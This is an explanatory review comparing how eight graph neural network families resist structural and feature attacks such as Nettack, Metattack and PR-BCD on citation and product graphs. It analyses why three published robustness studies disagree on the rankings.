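# How Graph Neural Network Families Differ in Robustness to Adversarial Attack

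## The eight models and the ways a graph can be attacked

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge links two nodes. Papers that cite one another form a graph, as do accounts that follow one another and products that customers buy together. Each node usually also has features, a list of numbers that describes it apart from its links. For a paper, the list might record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in the text. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from both the edges and the features.

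In node classification, every node belongs to one of a few classes, such as the subject of a paper, but only a small share of the nodes are labelled, and the model must predict the rest. Much later work follows the set-up that Kipf and Welling (2016) used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class and gave the model the features and citations of every paper in the graph, including the test papers. On PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers about diabetes in three classes, this comes to 60 labels. With so few labels, the edges provide much of the information. If most of the papers linked to a given paper are about type 1 diabetes, that paper probably is too.

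An attacker can exploit this same dependence. Someone who cannot alter the model may still be able to add a citation, follow an account or edit a profile, and a few such changes can flip a prediction. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, point to detectors of malware, fake accounts and fake news, where the people the system should catch also produce part of its data. GNN designs differ in how a node uses information from its neighbours, so some are likely to be more robust than others, but published rankings conflict.

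### How a layer combines a node with its neighbours

Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix of the graph, a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an edge joins two of them. $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, its degree $d_v$ is the number of those neighbours, and $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the nodes' features. A GNN layer starts from one vector per node, $h_v$, and produces a new one, $h_v'$. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write this as two steps:

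$$a_v = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v' = \text{COMBINE}(h_v, a_v).$$

The aggregation step reduces the neighbours' vectors to a single vector, for example by averaging them. The combination step merges that vector with the node's own. Some models do both in one step by treating the node as one of its own neighbours.

The first layer works on the raw features. After the second, a node's vector also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after $k$ layers it depends on everything within $k$ steps, or hops. The last layer gives one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers until the labelled nodes get a high probability for their correct class.

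The eight models below differ mainly in how much weight they give each of a node's neighbours and in how they handle the node's own vector.

### The update rules, family by family

In the formulas, $W$ (with or without an index) is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. Several models share one more ingredient, the normalised adjacency matrix

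$$\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the degrees after that addition. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that multiplying by $\hat{A}$ gives node $v$'s own vector weight $1/(d_v+1)$ and the vector of neighbour $u$ weight $1/\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}$. If a node has three neighbours, its own vector therefore gets weight 1/4. The vector of a neighbour that also has three neighbours gets 1/4, while that of a neighbour with fifteen gets 1/8.

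The spectral family consists of GCN, SGC and ChebNet. In all three, the graph alone fixes how the neighbours' features mix, whatever those features happen to be. GCN, the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, uses the rule

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W),$$

where $H$ stacks the vectors of all nodes. Each layer averages every node with its neighbours, using the weights just described, and then applies a learned transformation.

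SGC (simple graph convolution) drops the nonlinear function between the layers, so that the whole network collapses into

$$\hat{Y} = \text{softmax}(\hat{A}^K X W).$$

SGC averages the raw features over each node's neighbourhood $K$ times, then fits a linear classifier to the result. Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed it because they hypothesized that most of the benefit of a GCN comes from the local averaging. The averaging has no weights to learn, so it can be computed once, before training.

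ChebNet is older than both. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, built it on the normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ holds the ordinary degrees. Multiplying by $L$ replaces a node's value by the difference between that value and a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. With one weight matrix per term, a ChebNet layer is

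$$H' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} T_k(\tilde{L})\, H\, W_k\Big), \qquad T_k(\tilde L) = 2\tilde{L}\,T_{k-1}(\tilde L) - T_{k-2}(\tilde L),$$

with $T_0(\tilde L) = I$ and $T_1(\tilde L) = \tilde{L}$. Here $\tilde{L}$ is the Laplacian rescaled so that its eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the $T_k$ are the Chebyshev polynomials that give the model its name. A single layer adds up views of the graph that reach 0, 1, 2 and up to $K$ hops, and each view has learned weights of its own.

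GCN uses one set of weights for a node's own features and its neighbours' features, whereas ChebNet's $k=0$ term has a separate matrix, $W_0$, for the node's own features. This difference comes from the way Kipf and Welling derived GCN from ChebNet. They stopped the sum at $k=1$ and took the largest eigenvalue of $L$ to be 2. For a single feature $x$ this leaves $\theta_0 x - \theta_1 D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}x$, with one learned number for the node itself and another for its neighbours. They then simplified the model by setting $\theta_0 = -\theta_1 = \theta$, which gives $\theta(I + D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2})x$, and replaced the bracket by $\hat{A}$ because repeated multiplication by the bracket can make the numbers grow very large.

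The attention family has one member here, GAT, the graph attention network. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the fixed weights by learned ones:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} a_{vu} W h_u\Big), \qquad a_{vu} = \text{softmax}_u\big(\text{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{q}^\top [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u])\big).$$

A small learned function with parameters $\mathbf{q}$ scores each neighbour from its features and those of the node, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 over the neighbourhood. (LeakyReLU is a version of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.) In practice, a layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel and concatenates their outputs. The final layer averages them instead.

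In the diffusion family, APPNP and AirGNN, an ordinary neural network $f$ first makes a prediction for each node from that node's features alone, $H = f(X)$, and the graph comes in only afterwards. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, introduced APPNP, which repeats the step

$$Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\hat{A}Z^{(k)} + \alpha H, \qquad Z^{(0)} = H.$$

At every step, each node averages the current predictions around it and then mixes back in a fixed share $\alpha$ of its own initial prediction. This mixing, called a residual connection, allows many steps of spreading without all nodes converging to the same prediction, a problem called oversmoothing. The spreading has no weights of its own, but it still affects training because the error signal passes back through every step to $f$.

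AirGNN makes the share depend on the node. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, had noticed that residual connections help on ordinary nodes and hurt on nodes with corrupted features. Their rule, with the step size they use in their experiments, is

$$Y = \hat{A}Z^{(k)}, \qquad \beta_v = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\|Y_v - H_v\|},\, 0\Big), \qquad Z_v^{(k+1)} = (1-\beta_v)H_v + \beta_v Y_v.$$

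The further a node's initial prediction $H_v$ is from $Y_v$, the prediction based on its neighbourhood, the closer $\beta_v$ is to 1 and the less of the initial prediction the node keeps. If the distance is below the threshold $\gamma\lambda$, then $\beta_v$ is 0 and the node keeps its initial prediction unchanged. Liu and colleagues tune $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, for each graph and set $\gamma = 1/(2(1-\lambda))$.

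GraphSAGE represents the sampling family. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, wanted a model that could handle nodes it had never seen in training and graphs too large to process whole. In the version that averages,

$$h_v' = \sigma\big(W \cdot [\,h_v \,\|\, \text{mean}\{h_u : u \in S(v)\}\,]\big),$$

where $S(v)$ is a random sample of the neighbours. The layer averages the sampled neighbours, sets the average beside the node's own vector instead of blending the two, and so has separate weights for each. Hamilton and colleagues also tried other aggregators, including an elementwise maximum. Their main experiments used two layers with samples of 25 and 10 nodes.

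Last comes the isomorphism family, with GIN, the graph isomorphism network of Xu and colleagues:

$$h_v' = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)h_v + \sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u\Big).$$

GIN adds up the neighbours' features without dividing by the number of neighbours, then passes the sum through a small neural network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The number $\epsilon$ can be fixed or learned. GIN uses a sum because an average loses information. After averaging, a node with one neighbour of type a and one of type b looks the same as a node with two of each, whereas their sums differ. Xu and colleagues proved that a network built this way can distinguish any two graphs that are distinguished by the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a classic procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same shape. They were mainly concerned with classifying whole graphs, and they remark that models which average still do well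 at classifying nodes.

### What an attacker may change, when, and with what knowledge

A structural attack adds or removes edges between existing nodes. A feature attack changes the features of existing nodes but not the edges. An injection attack adds new nodes, with features the attacker chooses, and connects them to the graph. On a social network, examples of the three would be following real accounts, rewriting a profile and registering a batch of fake accounts. An attacker who can do one often cannot do the others.

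The budget limits how much the attacker may change. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, write it as a cap $\Delta$ on the total difference between the original graph $(A, X)$ and the changed one $(A', X')$:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{j}|X_{uj} - X'_{uj}| + \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

Every edge added or removed costs 1, and so does every binary feature switched on or off.

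A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, usually with a budget of a few changes to the graph. A global attack, often called "untargeted", is meant to lower accuracy over the whole graph, and its budget is a percentage of all edges. Wu, Cui and colleagues allowed 2 or 4 changes per node in their targeted attacks and between 2% and 10% of the edges in their global ones.

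For targeted attacks, it helps to know how secure a prediction was beforehand, as measured by its margin. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the node. Many attacks work by reducing the margin directly.

Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model both trains and predicts on the altered graph. Ngo and colleagues use the same altered graph to test both. They first check the model trained on the clean graph, then retrain it on the altered graph and check again. When Nettack, a targeted attack, changed a single edge or feature per target on the Cora citation graph, GCN misclassified 29.6% of the targets in the evasion test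 and 33.5% after retraining.

An attacker normally needs a model to work out which changes will do damage. A white-box attacker has full access to the model under attack. In the more common grey-box setting, the attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the trained model, so they train a stand-in, called a surrogate, and work out the changes on that. A transferred attack is computed on the surrogate and then used on a different model, on the assumption that changes that fool the first will also fool the second. An adaptive attack is computed directly against the model being tested. For example, if someone works out ten false edges on a GCN and uses them against a GIN, the attack is transferred, but it would be adaptive if they had worked out the edges on the GIN itself.

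Experiments vary widely in which of the two they use. Ngo and colleagues keep each attack's surrogate the same for every target model, reasoning that real attackers may not know the architecture. A defender who wants to know the worst case needs the adaptive version.

### Nettack, Metattack and PR-BCD

Three structural attacks come up again and again in the literature on robustness, and two of them, Nettack and Metattack, can also change features.

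*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner et al., 2018) introduced Nettack, a targeted attack. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity, which reduces the class scores to $\hat{A}^2XW$. For each permitted change, Nettack computes how far the highest-scoring wrong class would exceed the target node's original class. It makes the most damaging change and repeats until the budget runs out. It skips changes that would noticeably alter the degree distribution or give a node features that do not normally occur together.

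Metattack (also spelled Mettack) is a global poisoning attack from Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). It treats the graph as a hyperparameter and computes a meta-gradient, which estimates how the surrogate model's errors after training would change if a given edge were added or removed. The attacker uses these gradients to alter the graph, and even small changes can leave a GNN less accurate than a baseline that ignores the edges.

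PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) comes from Geisler and colleagues' *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021). According to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), the method gives each possible edge change a probability between 0 and 1 and uses gradient steps to update a random block of these probabilities. After each step, it scales them back so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget. It keeps the promising entries in the block and replaces the rest with newly drawn ones. Finally, it samples several altered graphs from the probabilities and returns the most damaging one.

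The random blocks save memory. PubMed has about 194 million pairs of nodes, and each pair is an edge an attacker could add or remove. Mujkanovic and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), attacked a graph of 169,000 papers, which has about 14 billion pairs, using blocks of only one million pairs. They ran 200 rounds with changing blocks, then 50 more on the best block they found. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) reports that Geisler and colleagues scaled the method up to graphs of 100 million nodes.

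PR-BCD needs only gradients from the model, so an attacker can compute them on a surrogate or on the model under test. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the model under test. Nettack depends more on its surrogate, $\hat{A}^2XW$, which is an SGC with $K=2$. Its perturbations are therefore computed on a close relative of GCN and SGC, whichever model they are later tested on.

### Four common graphs, and homophily

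Most of the evidence on robustness comes from a few small graphs. In Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record the words in each paper. In Amazon Photo, the nodes are products, and an edge joins two products that customers often buy together.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
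| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 238,162 | 8 | 745 |

The first three rows are based on Kipf and Welling and on Veličković and colleagues, and the last is based on Wu, Cui and colleagues. The edge count for Amazon Photo almost certainly includes each link twice, once in each direction, as is common in software, which would make the number of distinct links about 119,000.

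Accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable when the papers use different versions of a graph. Many papers on attacks keep only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes in which a path of edges joins any two. This reduces Cora to 2,485 nodes and Citeseer to 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, removing more than a third of Citeseer's nodes. PubMed is already connected, so it stays the same. Klicpera and colleagues use another version of Cora, called Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

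The sizes of the graphs also affect what a budget means. A node has about 4 neighbours on average in Cora, just under 3 in Citeseer, 4.5 in PubMed and 31 in Amazon Photo. Four false edges double the neighbourhood of a typical Cora paper but enlarge that of a typical Amazon product by about an eighth. A global budget of 5% of edges is roughly 270 edges on the full Cora graph and about 6,000 on Amazon Photo.

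One further property describes how the classes lie on the graph. Homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, define it as

$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_v$ the class of node $v$. If edges fell at random among $C$ classes of equal size, $h$ would be about $1/C$, which is 0.14 for seven classes and 0.33 for three. A graph is homophilous when $h$ lies well above that level and heterophilous when it lies well below, so the same value of $h$ can mean different things on graphs with different numbers of classes. Ngo and colleagues count Cora, Citeseer and PubMed as homophilous, and use two other graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, as heterophilous examples.

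### A small example

In a simple example, a target node and its three neighbours each have a single feature with value 1. The model only takes the plain average of this feature over the node and its neighbours. A positive result means one class and a negative result the other, so the distance from zero is the margin. On the clean graph the result is $(1+1+1+1)/4 = 1$.

Attack A adds a false neighbour with the value $-1$. This is a structural attack if that neighbour was already somewhere in the graph, and an injection attack if the attacker created it. The average now runs over five values:

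$$\frac{1+1+1+1-1}{5} = 0.6.$$

Attack B leaves the edges alone and changes the target's own value from 1 to $-1$, which makes it a feature attack:

$$\frac{-1+1+1+1}{4} = 0.5.$$

Neither attack flips the prediction, but B does slightly more damage. Each attack puts one false value of $-1$ into an average that would be 1 if that value were 1, so the average drops by twice the false value's weight. That weight is one fifth under A, because the extra neighbour enlarges the group, and one quarter under B. An attacker who could only add neighbours of value $-1$ would need four to bring the average to zero and five to make it negative.

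## What published comparisons report and where they contradict each other

In three studies, researchers attacked several of the eight models under a common set-up, so the models can be ranked. Wu and colleagues, the only team to test all eight, ranked the diffusion family most robust and called GraphSAGE and GIN highly vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues also found APPNP robust, but in their tests GraphSAGE kept twice as many correct predictions as GCN. In the newest and largest study, from May 2026, Ngo and colleagues found GraphSAGE the most resilient of the four undefended models they tested. GAT ranked first in one study and last in another, although both used the same attack on the same graph.

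### How the three teams set up their attacks

Wu and colleagues attacked only the edges, always before training. They used Metattack, Nettack and a baseline that adds or deletes edges at random. They trained every model for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) with a dropout rate of 0.5, which turns off a random half of the units at each training step. The results are averages over ten runs, reported without standard deviations. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they picked Nettack's targets.

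Zhu and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model resists structural attacks better if it processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. GCN and GAT mix the two, while GraphSAGE, APPNP and four other models in the study keep them separate. They also tested an MLP, which structural attacks cannot affect because it ignores the edges.

For Nettack, the researchers drew three random sets of 60 target nodes and attacked every model on the same targets. They avoided the usual method, which selects only nodes that GCN classifies correctly, because they thought it favoured GCN. Each target's budget equalled its degree. In a separate test with a budget of one, at least 99% of Nettack's effective changes on the three citation graphs were added edges. A budget equal to the degree therefore lets the attacker give a node about as many false neighbours as it has true ones.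 For Metattack, the budget was 20% of the edges.

Ngo and colleagues mainly wanted to compare attacks, so their ranking of models is a by-product. They ran seven attacks on GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE, PNA (a model outside the eight, which combines several ways of aggregating neighbours) and a set of defended models. Of their 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were for tuning. For GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings per model on every split of the citation graphs. They then attacked each model on 50 nodes that it had classified correctly: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the largest margin, the ten with the smallest margin, and ten chosen at random.

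| | Wu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) | Zhu and colleagues (2022) | Ngo and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from the eight | All eight | GCN, GAT, APPNP, GraphSAGE | GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN |
| Main attacks | Metattack, Nettack, random edges | Metattack, Nettack | Nettack and six other targeted attacks |
| Timing | Poisoning | Poisoning and evasion | Poisoning and evasion |
| Budget | 2–10% of edges; 2 or 4 changes per target | 20% of edges; as many changes per target as it has neighbours | 1 to 5 changes per target |
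| Targets | Not stated | 60 random nodes, three times | 50 correctly classified nodes, mixed by degree and margin |
| Tuning | Same dropout and epochs for every model | Settings fixed per model | Full search for every model and split |
| Repeats | 10 runs | 3 sets of altered graphs | 5 splits, 3 runs each |
| Order found | Diffusion first in most Metattack tests; GAT first in most Nettack tests; ChebNet usually last | Nettack: APPNP, then GraphSAGE, then GCN and GAT close together | GraphSAGE first; GIN second under Nettack evasion |

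### Diffusion models lead in most tests that include them

The next table shows the percentage of nodes that each model in the study by Wu and colleagues classified correctly after poisoning. In the columns shown, Metattack changed 10% of the edges and Nettack made two changes per target.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | PubMed, Metattack | Photo, Metattack | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Nettack | PubMed, Nettack | Photo, Nettack |
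|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 73.3 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 28.3 | 72.5 |
| SGC | 72.3 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 91.2 |
| ChebNet | 59.3 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 33.9 | 58.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 | 42.9 |
| GAT | 75.5 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 89.3 |
| APPNP | 76.2 | 66.0 | 58.9 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 91.5 |
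| AirGNN | 76.6 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 76.4 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 30.0 | 75.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 68.9 | 48.8 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 76.9 | 62.3 |
| GIN | 70.2 | 60.5 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 27.4 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |

The diffusion models AirGNN and APPNP came first and second on Cora and Citeseer at every strength of Metattack. AirGNN beat GCN by only three points on Cora at 10% strength, but on Amazon Photo APPNP beat GAT, the next best model, by almost ten. PubMed was the exception, with SGC ahead of both diffusion models.

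Wu and colleagues compared average margins on Cora under Metattack and found that APPNP had the largest. This is weak evidence of robustness because they computed the margins from the scores before the softmax, which can have a different scale in each model. A model with larger scores throughout has larger margins without being more robust.

Zhu and colleagues report a much bigger lead for APPNP under Nettack. Each cell below shows percentage accuracy on the clean graph and then after poisoning.

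| Model | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Nettack | PubMed, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 → 18.3 | 72.8 → 20.6 | 85.0 → 5.6 | 83.1 → 32.0 | 75.3 → 49.4 |
| GAT | 84.4 → 13.9 | 70.0 → 8.9 | 83.3 → 7.2 | 83.7 → 41.7 | 73.4 → 48.4 |
| APPNP | 72.2 → 58.3 | 68.3 → 56.1 | 86.7 → 79.4 | 72.9 → 62.6 | 69.6 → 49.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 → 36.7 | 70.6 → 31.7 | 84.4 → 33.3 | 82.2 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 59.7 |
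| MLP (no edges) | 64.4 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 64.6 | 67.7 |

Each Nettack figure covers 180 attacks. When the attack on Cora came before training (poisoning), APPNP classified 58.3% of targets correctly, GraphSAGE 36.7%, GCN 18.3% and GAT 13.9%. When it came after training (evasion), APPNP classified 67.8% correctly, GraphSAGE 44.4%, GCN 23.9% and GAT 12.2%. APPNP, GraphSAGE and GCN rank in the same order on Citeseer and PubMed under both attacks.

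In exchange, APPNP was about ten points less accurate than the other three GNNs on the clean Cora graph. Zhu and colleagues had set α to 0.9, so a node took only one tenth of each update from its neighborhood. The MLP, which ignores edges, still beat the poisoned APPNP in all five columns, so ignoring the edges would have worked better on these graphs under attacks this heavy.

Under Metattack on Citeseer, APPNP lost its lead, finishing level with GCN and ten points behind GraphSAGE. The two studies agree that APPNP does well, but they do not show that a diffusion model beats every other family under every structural attack. Ngo and colleagues tested neither APPNP nor AirGNN, and AirGNN's figures come from one team.

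### GraphSAGE ranks near the bottom, in the middle or at the top

Under Nettack on Cora, Wu and colleagues measured accuracies of 59.1% for GraphSAGE and 65.6% for GCN, while Zhu and colleagues measured 36.7% for GraphSAGE and 18.3% for GCN. Zhu's harsher attack budget explains why both accuracies are lower, but not why the order is reversed. In Zhu's tests, GraphSAGE was also more accurate than GCN under Nettack on Citeseer and PubMed, and under Metattack on both tested graphs where connected nodes usually share a class.

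Ngo and colleagues agree with Zhu. They averaged Nettack's success rate over Cora, Citeseer and PubMed and over budgets of one to five changes. In the evasion test, GraphSAGE misclassified 44.8% of the targets and GIN, the next best, misclassified 48.5%. After retraining on the altered graph, GraphSAGE misclassified 48.0%, while the other three models misclassified between 53.4% and 57.4%. Each average covers 11,250 attacks (15 combinations of graph and budget, 15 runs, 50 targets), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of targets. But the gap is modest, and GraphSAGE still misclassified almost half of its targets. On the larger graph ogbn-arxiv, it did worse than GCN against the strongest attack.

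The data also do not fully support calling GraphSAGE "highly vulnerable". In Wu's Metattack tests at 10%, GraphSAGE ranked sixth of eight on Cora and Amazon Photo and seventh on PubMed, but fourth on Citeseer, ahead of GCN. Under Nettack on PubMed, it kept 76.9% of its predictions, compared with 28.3% for GCN, the largest difference between those two models in the three studies.

Much of GraphSAGE's deficit in Wu's study existed before any attack. On clean Cora it scored 66.2%, seven points behind GCN, whereas in Zhu's tests the two were within a point of each other. GraphSAGE would rank above GCN on Cora in Wu's study too if the ranking used the accuracy each model lost under attack instead of the accuracy it had left.

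Another result casts doubt on GraphSAGE's score of 66.2% on the clean Cora graph. When Wu and colleagues changed 5% of the edges at random, GraphSAGE scored 72.3%, about six points higher. Random changes should not help that much. More likely, the two experiments also differed in some other way, which changed the score by about as much as GraphSAGE trailed GCN.

The better evidence suggests that GraphSAGE is more robust than GCN, at least on small citation graphs and under Nettack. Zhu and Ngo reached this result with different targets, budgets and training. In the study that contradicts them, GraphSAGE trained poorly even without an attack.

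### GAT is either the best or the worst under Nettack

The disagreement over GAT is wider. Wu and colleagues report 81.6% for GAT on Cora under Nettack, more than ten points above any other model, and it also came first on Citeseer and PubMed. Zhu and colleagues found that GAT kept 13.9% on Cora, 8.9% on Citeseer and 7.2% on PubMed. Both teams poisoned the same 2,485-node version of Cora.

Zhu's figures rule out a large advantage for GAT over GCN under that set-up, whereas Wu and colleagues found a large advantage. Zhu's figures don't show that GAT is weaker, because the two are only eight targets apart out of 180 on Cora, and GAT is slightly ahead on PubMed.

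Wu's Nettack results for GAT are hard to interpret because they exceed the model's accuracy without an attack. GAT classified 75.5% of nodes correctly on clean Cora and 67.2% on clean Citeseer, but scored 81.6% and 85.7% under Nettack. The likely reason is that the Nettack figures cover only the targets, and that the targets were easier to classify than the average node. Choosing only nodes that some model had classified correctly beforehand would be enough to cause this. A separate experiment in the same paper fits this explanation: on five of six artificial graphs, GCN classified all its Nettack targets correctly before the attack. Without each model's clean accuracy on the targets, readers can't tell how many predictions the attack flipped.

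Wu's and Zhu's comparisons of GAT and GCN contradict each other on targeted attacks but nearly agree on Metattack, a global attack. In Wu's tests at a 10% perturbation rate, GAT is level with GCN on Cora and PubMed, and ahead on Citeseer and Amazon Photo. In Zhu's tests, GAT is ten points ahead on Cora and one point behind on Citeseer. Both sets of results are compatible with GAT being about as robust as GCN against global attacks, or somewhat more so.

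Wu and colleagues offer one more argument for GAT. They computed Metattack on one model, used it on another, and compared the damage with that of an attack computed on the second model itself:

$$\text{ATR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}}$ is the model's accuracy under the transferred attack, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}$ is its accuracy under the attack designed for that model. A high value means the transferred attack did comparatively little harm. GAT and APPNP had the highest values as targets, and the team took this as a sign of strong robustness.

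A high ATR does not show that a model is robust, because a model can also get one by being weak against attacks made for it. Suppose a transferred attack leaves two models at 70% accuracy, and the attacks made for them leave one at 50% and the other at 68%. The first model has an ATR of 0.40 and the second 0.03, although the second is more robust. The measure shows that attacks computed on other models transfer badly to GAT, but not how GAT would fare against an attacker who knew that the target was a GAT.

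### SGC, ChebNet and GIN rest on thinner evidence

The rankings of SGC and ChebNet above come from Wu and colleagues alone, and several of the numbers are odd, most clearly those behind SGC's lead on PubMed. SGC scored 79.1% on the clean graph, 80.4% after Metattack had changed 2% of the edges and 80.3% after it had changed 10%. When the team changed 5% of the edges at random, SGC dropped to 74.5%, even though an attack designed to do damage had apparently done none. Until someone repeats the experiment, SGC's first place on PubMed is weak evidence that the model is robust.

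The Nettack results on PubMed also look strange. GCN, GIN and AirGNN scored between 28% and 30%, while the other five models scored between 73% and 78%. Model family does not explain the split, since AirGNN scored low and APPNP did not. Similarity to Nettack's surrogate model does not explain it either, since SGC is the closest match but was in the higher-scoring group. Wu and colleagues suggest that AirGNN may be weak against changes to the graph's structure, but such a weakness hardly shows on Citeseer, where AirGNN came second under the same attack.

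ChebNet finished last or joint last in six of the eight attack columns, but it was already the weakest model on clean Cora, at 59.3% accuracy. On clean Amazon Photo it reached only 49.2%, while SGC, GAT and APPNP all exceeded 91%. A model that misclassifies half the nodes in an unattacked graph has not trained properly, so its accuracy under attack is weak evidence about the robustness of its design.

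GIN scored only 29.6% on clean Amazon Photo, so its 27.4% under Metattack mainly reflects failed training. Where GIN trained well, its robustness looks ordinary. On PubMed, it lost about three points to Metattack and finished ahead of GCN and GAT. In the study by Ngo and colleagues, who tuned every model, it came second of four under Nettack evasion. The claim that GIN is highly vulnerable therefore has little support outside the graphs on which one team trained it badly.

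### Differences in design that could cause the contradictions

No two of the three studies differ in only one respect, so the published numbers cannot settle which difference caused which disagreement. The candidates are these:

- The budget per target is two changes in the Nettack table from Wu and colleagues, whatever the node's degree. Zhu and colleagues allowed one change per existing neighbour, and Ngo and colleagues averaged over one to five. The effect can be drastic. On PubMed, a single change made Ngo's poisoned GCN misclassify 34.1% of its targets, while under Zhu's budget GCN ended up wrong on 94.4%.
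- Zhu's targets are a random sample and include nodes that a model gets wrong without any attack. Ngo's are all correct at the start, and two fifths of them sit at the extremes of degree. Wu's are unknown.
- Zhu attacked all models on the same targets. Ngo chose targets separately for each model, from the nodes that this model had classified correctly, so GraphSAGE and GCN did not necessarily face the same task.
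- Ngo tuned every model on every split, Zhu used one group of settings per model, and Wu trained all models with the same dropout and number of epochs. Uniform settings look fair, but they suit some designs better than others.
- GCN reached 73.5% on clean Cora in Wu's study and 83.1% in Zhu's. The model and the version of the graph are nominally the same, so the training must have differed, whether in the labels, the settings or the code.
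- Models with the same name are not always the same model. Zhu ran GraphSAGE without sampling, so that it averaged over all neighbours, and gave APPNP an α of 0.9. Wu and colleagues do not state their α.
- Metattack changed at most 10% of the edges in one study and 20% in the other, and Ngo did not use it.
- Ngo's description of Cora pairs the node count of the full graph, 2,708, with the 5,069 edges that Zhu counts in the largest connected component. The same happens with Citeseer. It is therefore unclear which version of these graphs the benchmark ran on.

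The choice of labelled nodes deserves more attention than it gets in any of the three studies. In *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) kept the share of labelled nodes at 10% and changed only which nodes were labelled. One of their methods labels the nodes with the highest degree in each class. The other adds nodes to the training set one at a time, choosing the node with the most neighbours that still have few labelled neighbours. They measured robustness as the number of edge changes an attacker needs to reach a given success rate in targeted poisoning attacks.

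The attacker often needed two to four times as many changes as when the labelled nodes were chosen at random. Labelling more random nodes sometimes helped too, but much less. Miller and colleagues compared training sets, so their result does not rank the families. But it means that two teams could attack the same model on the same graph with the same budget and get very different results just because they labelled different nodes.

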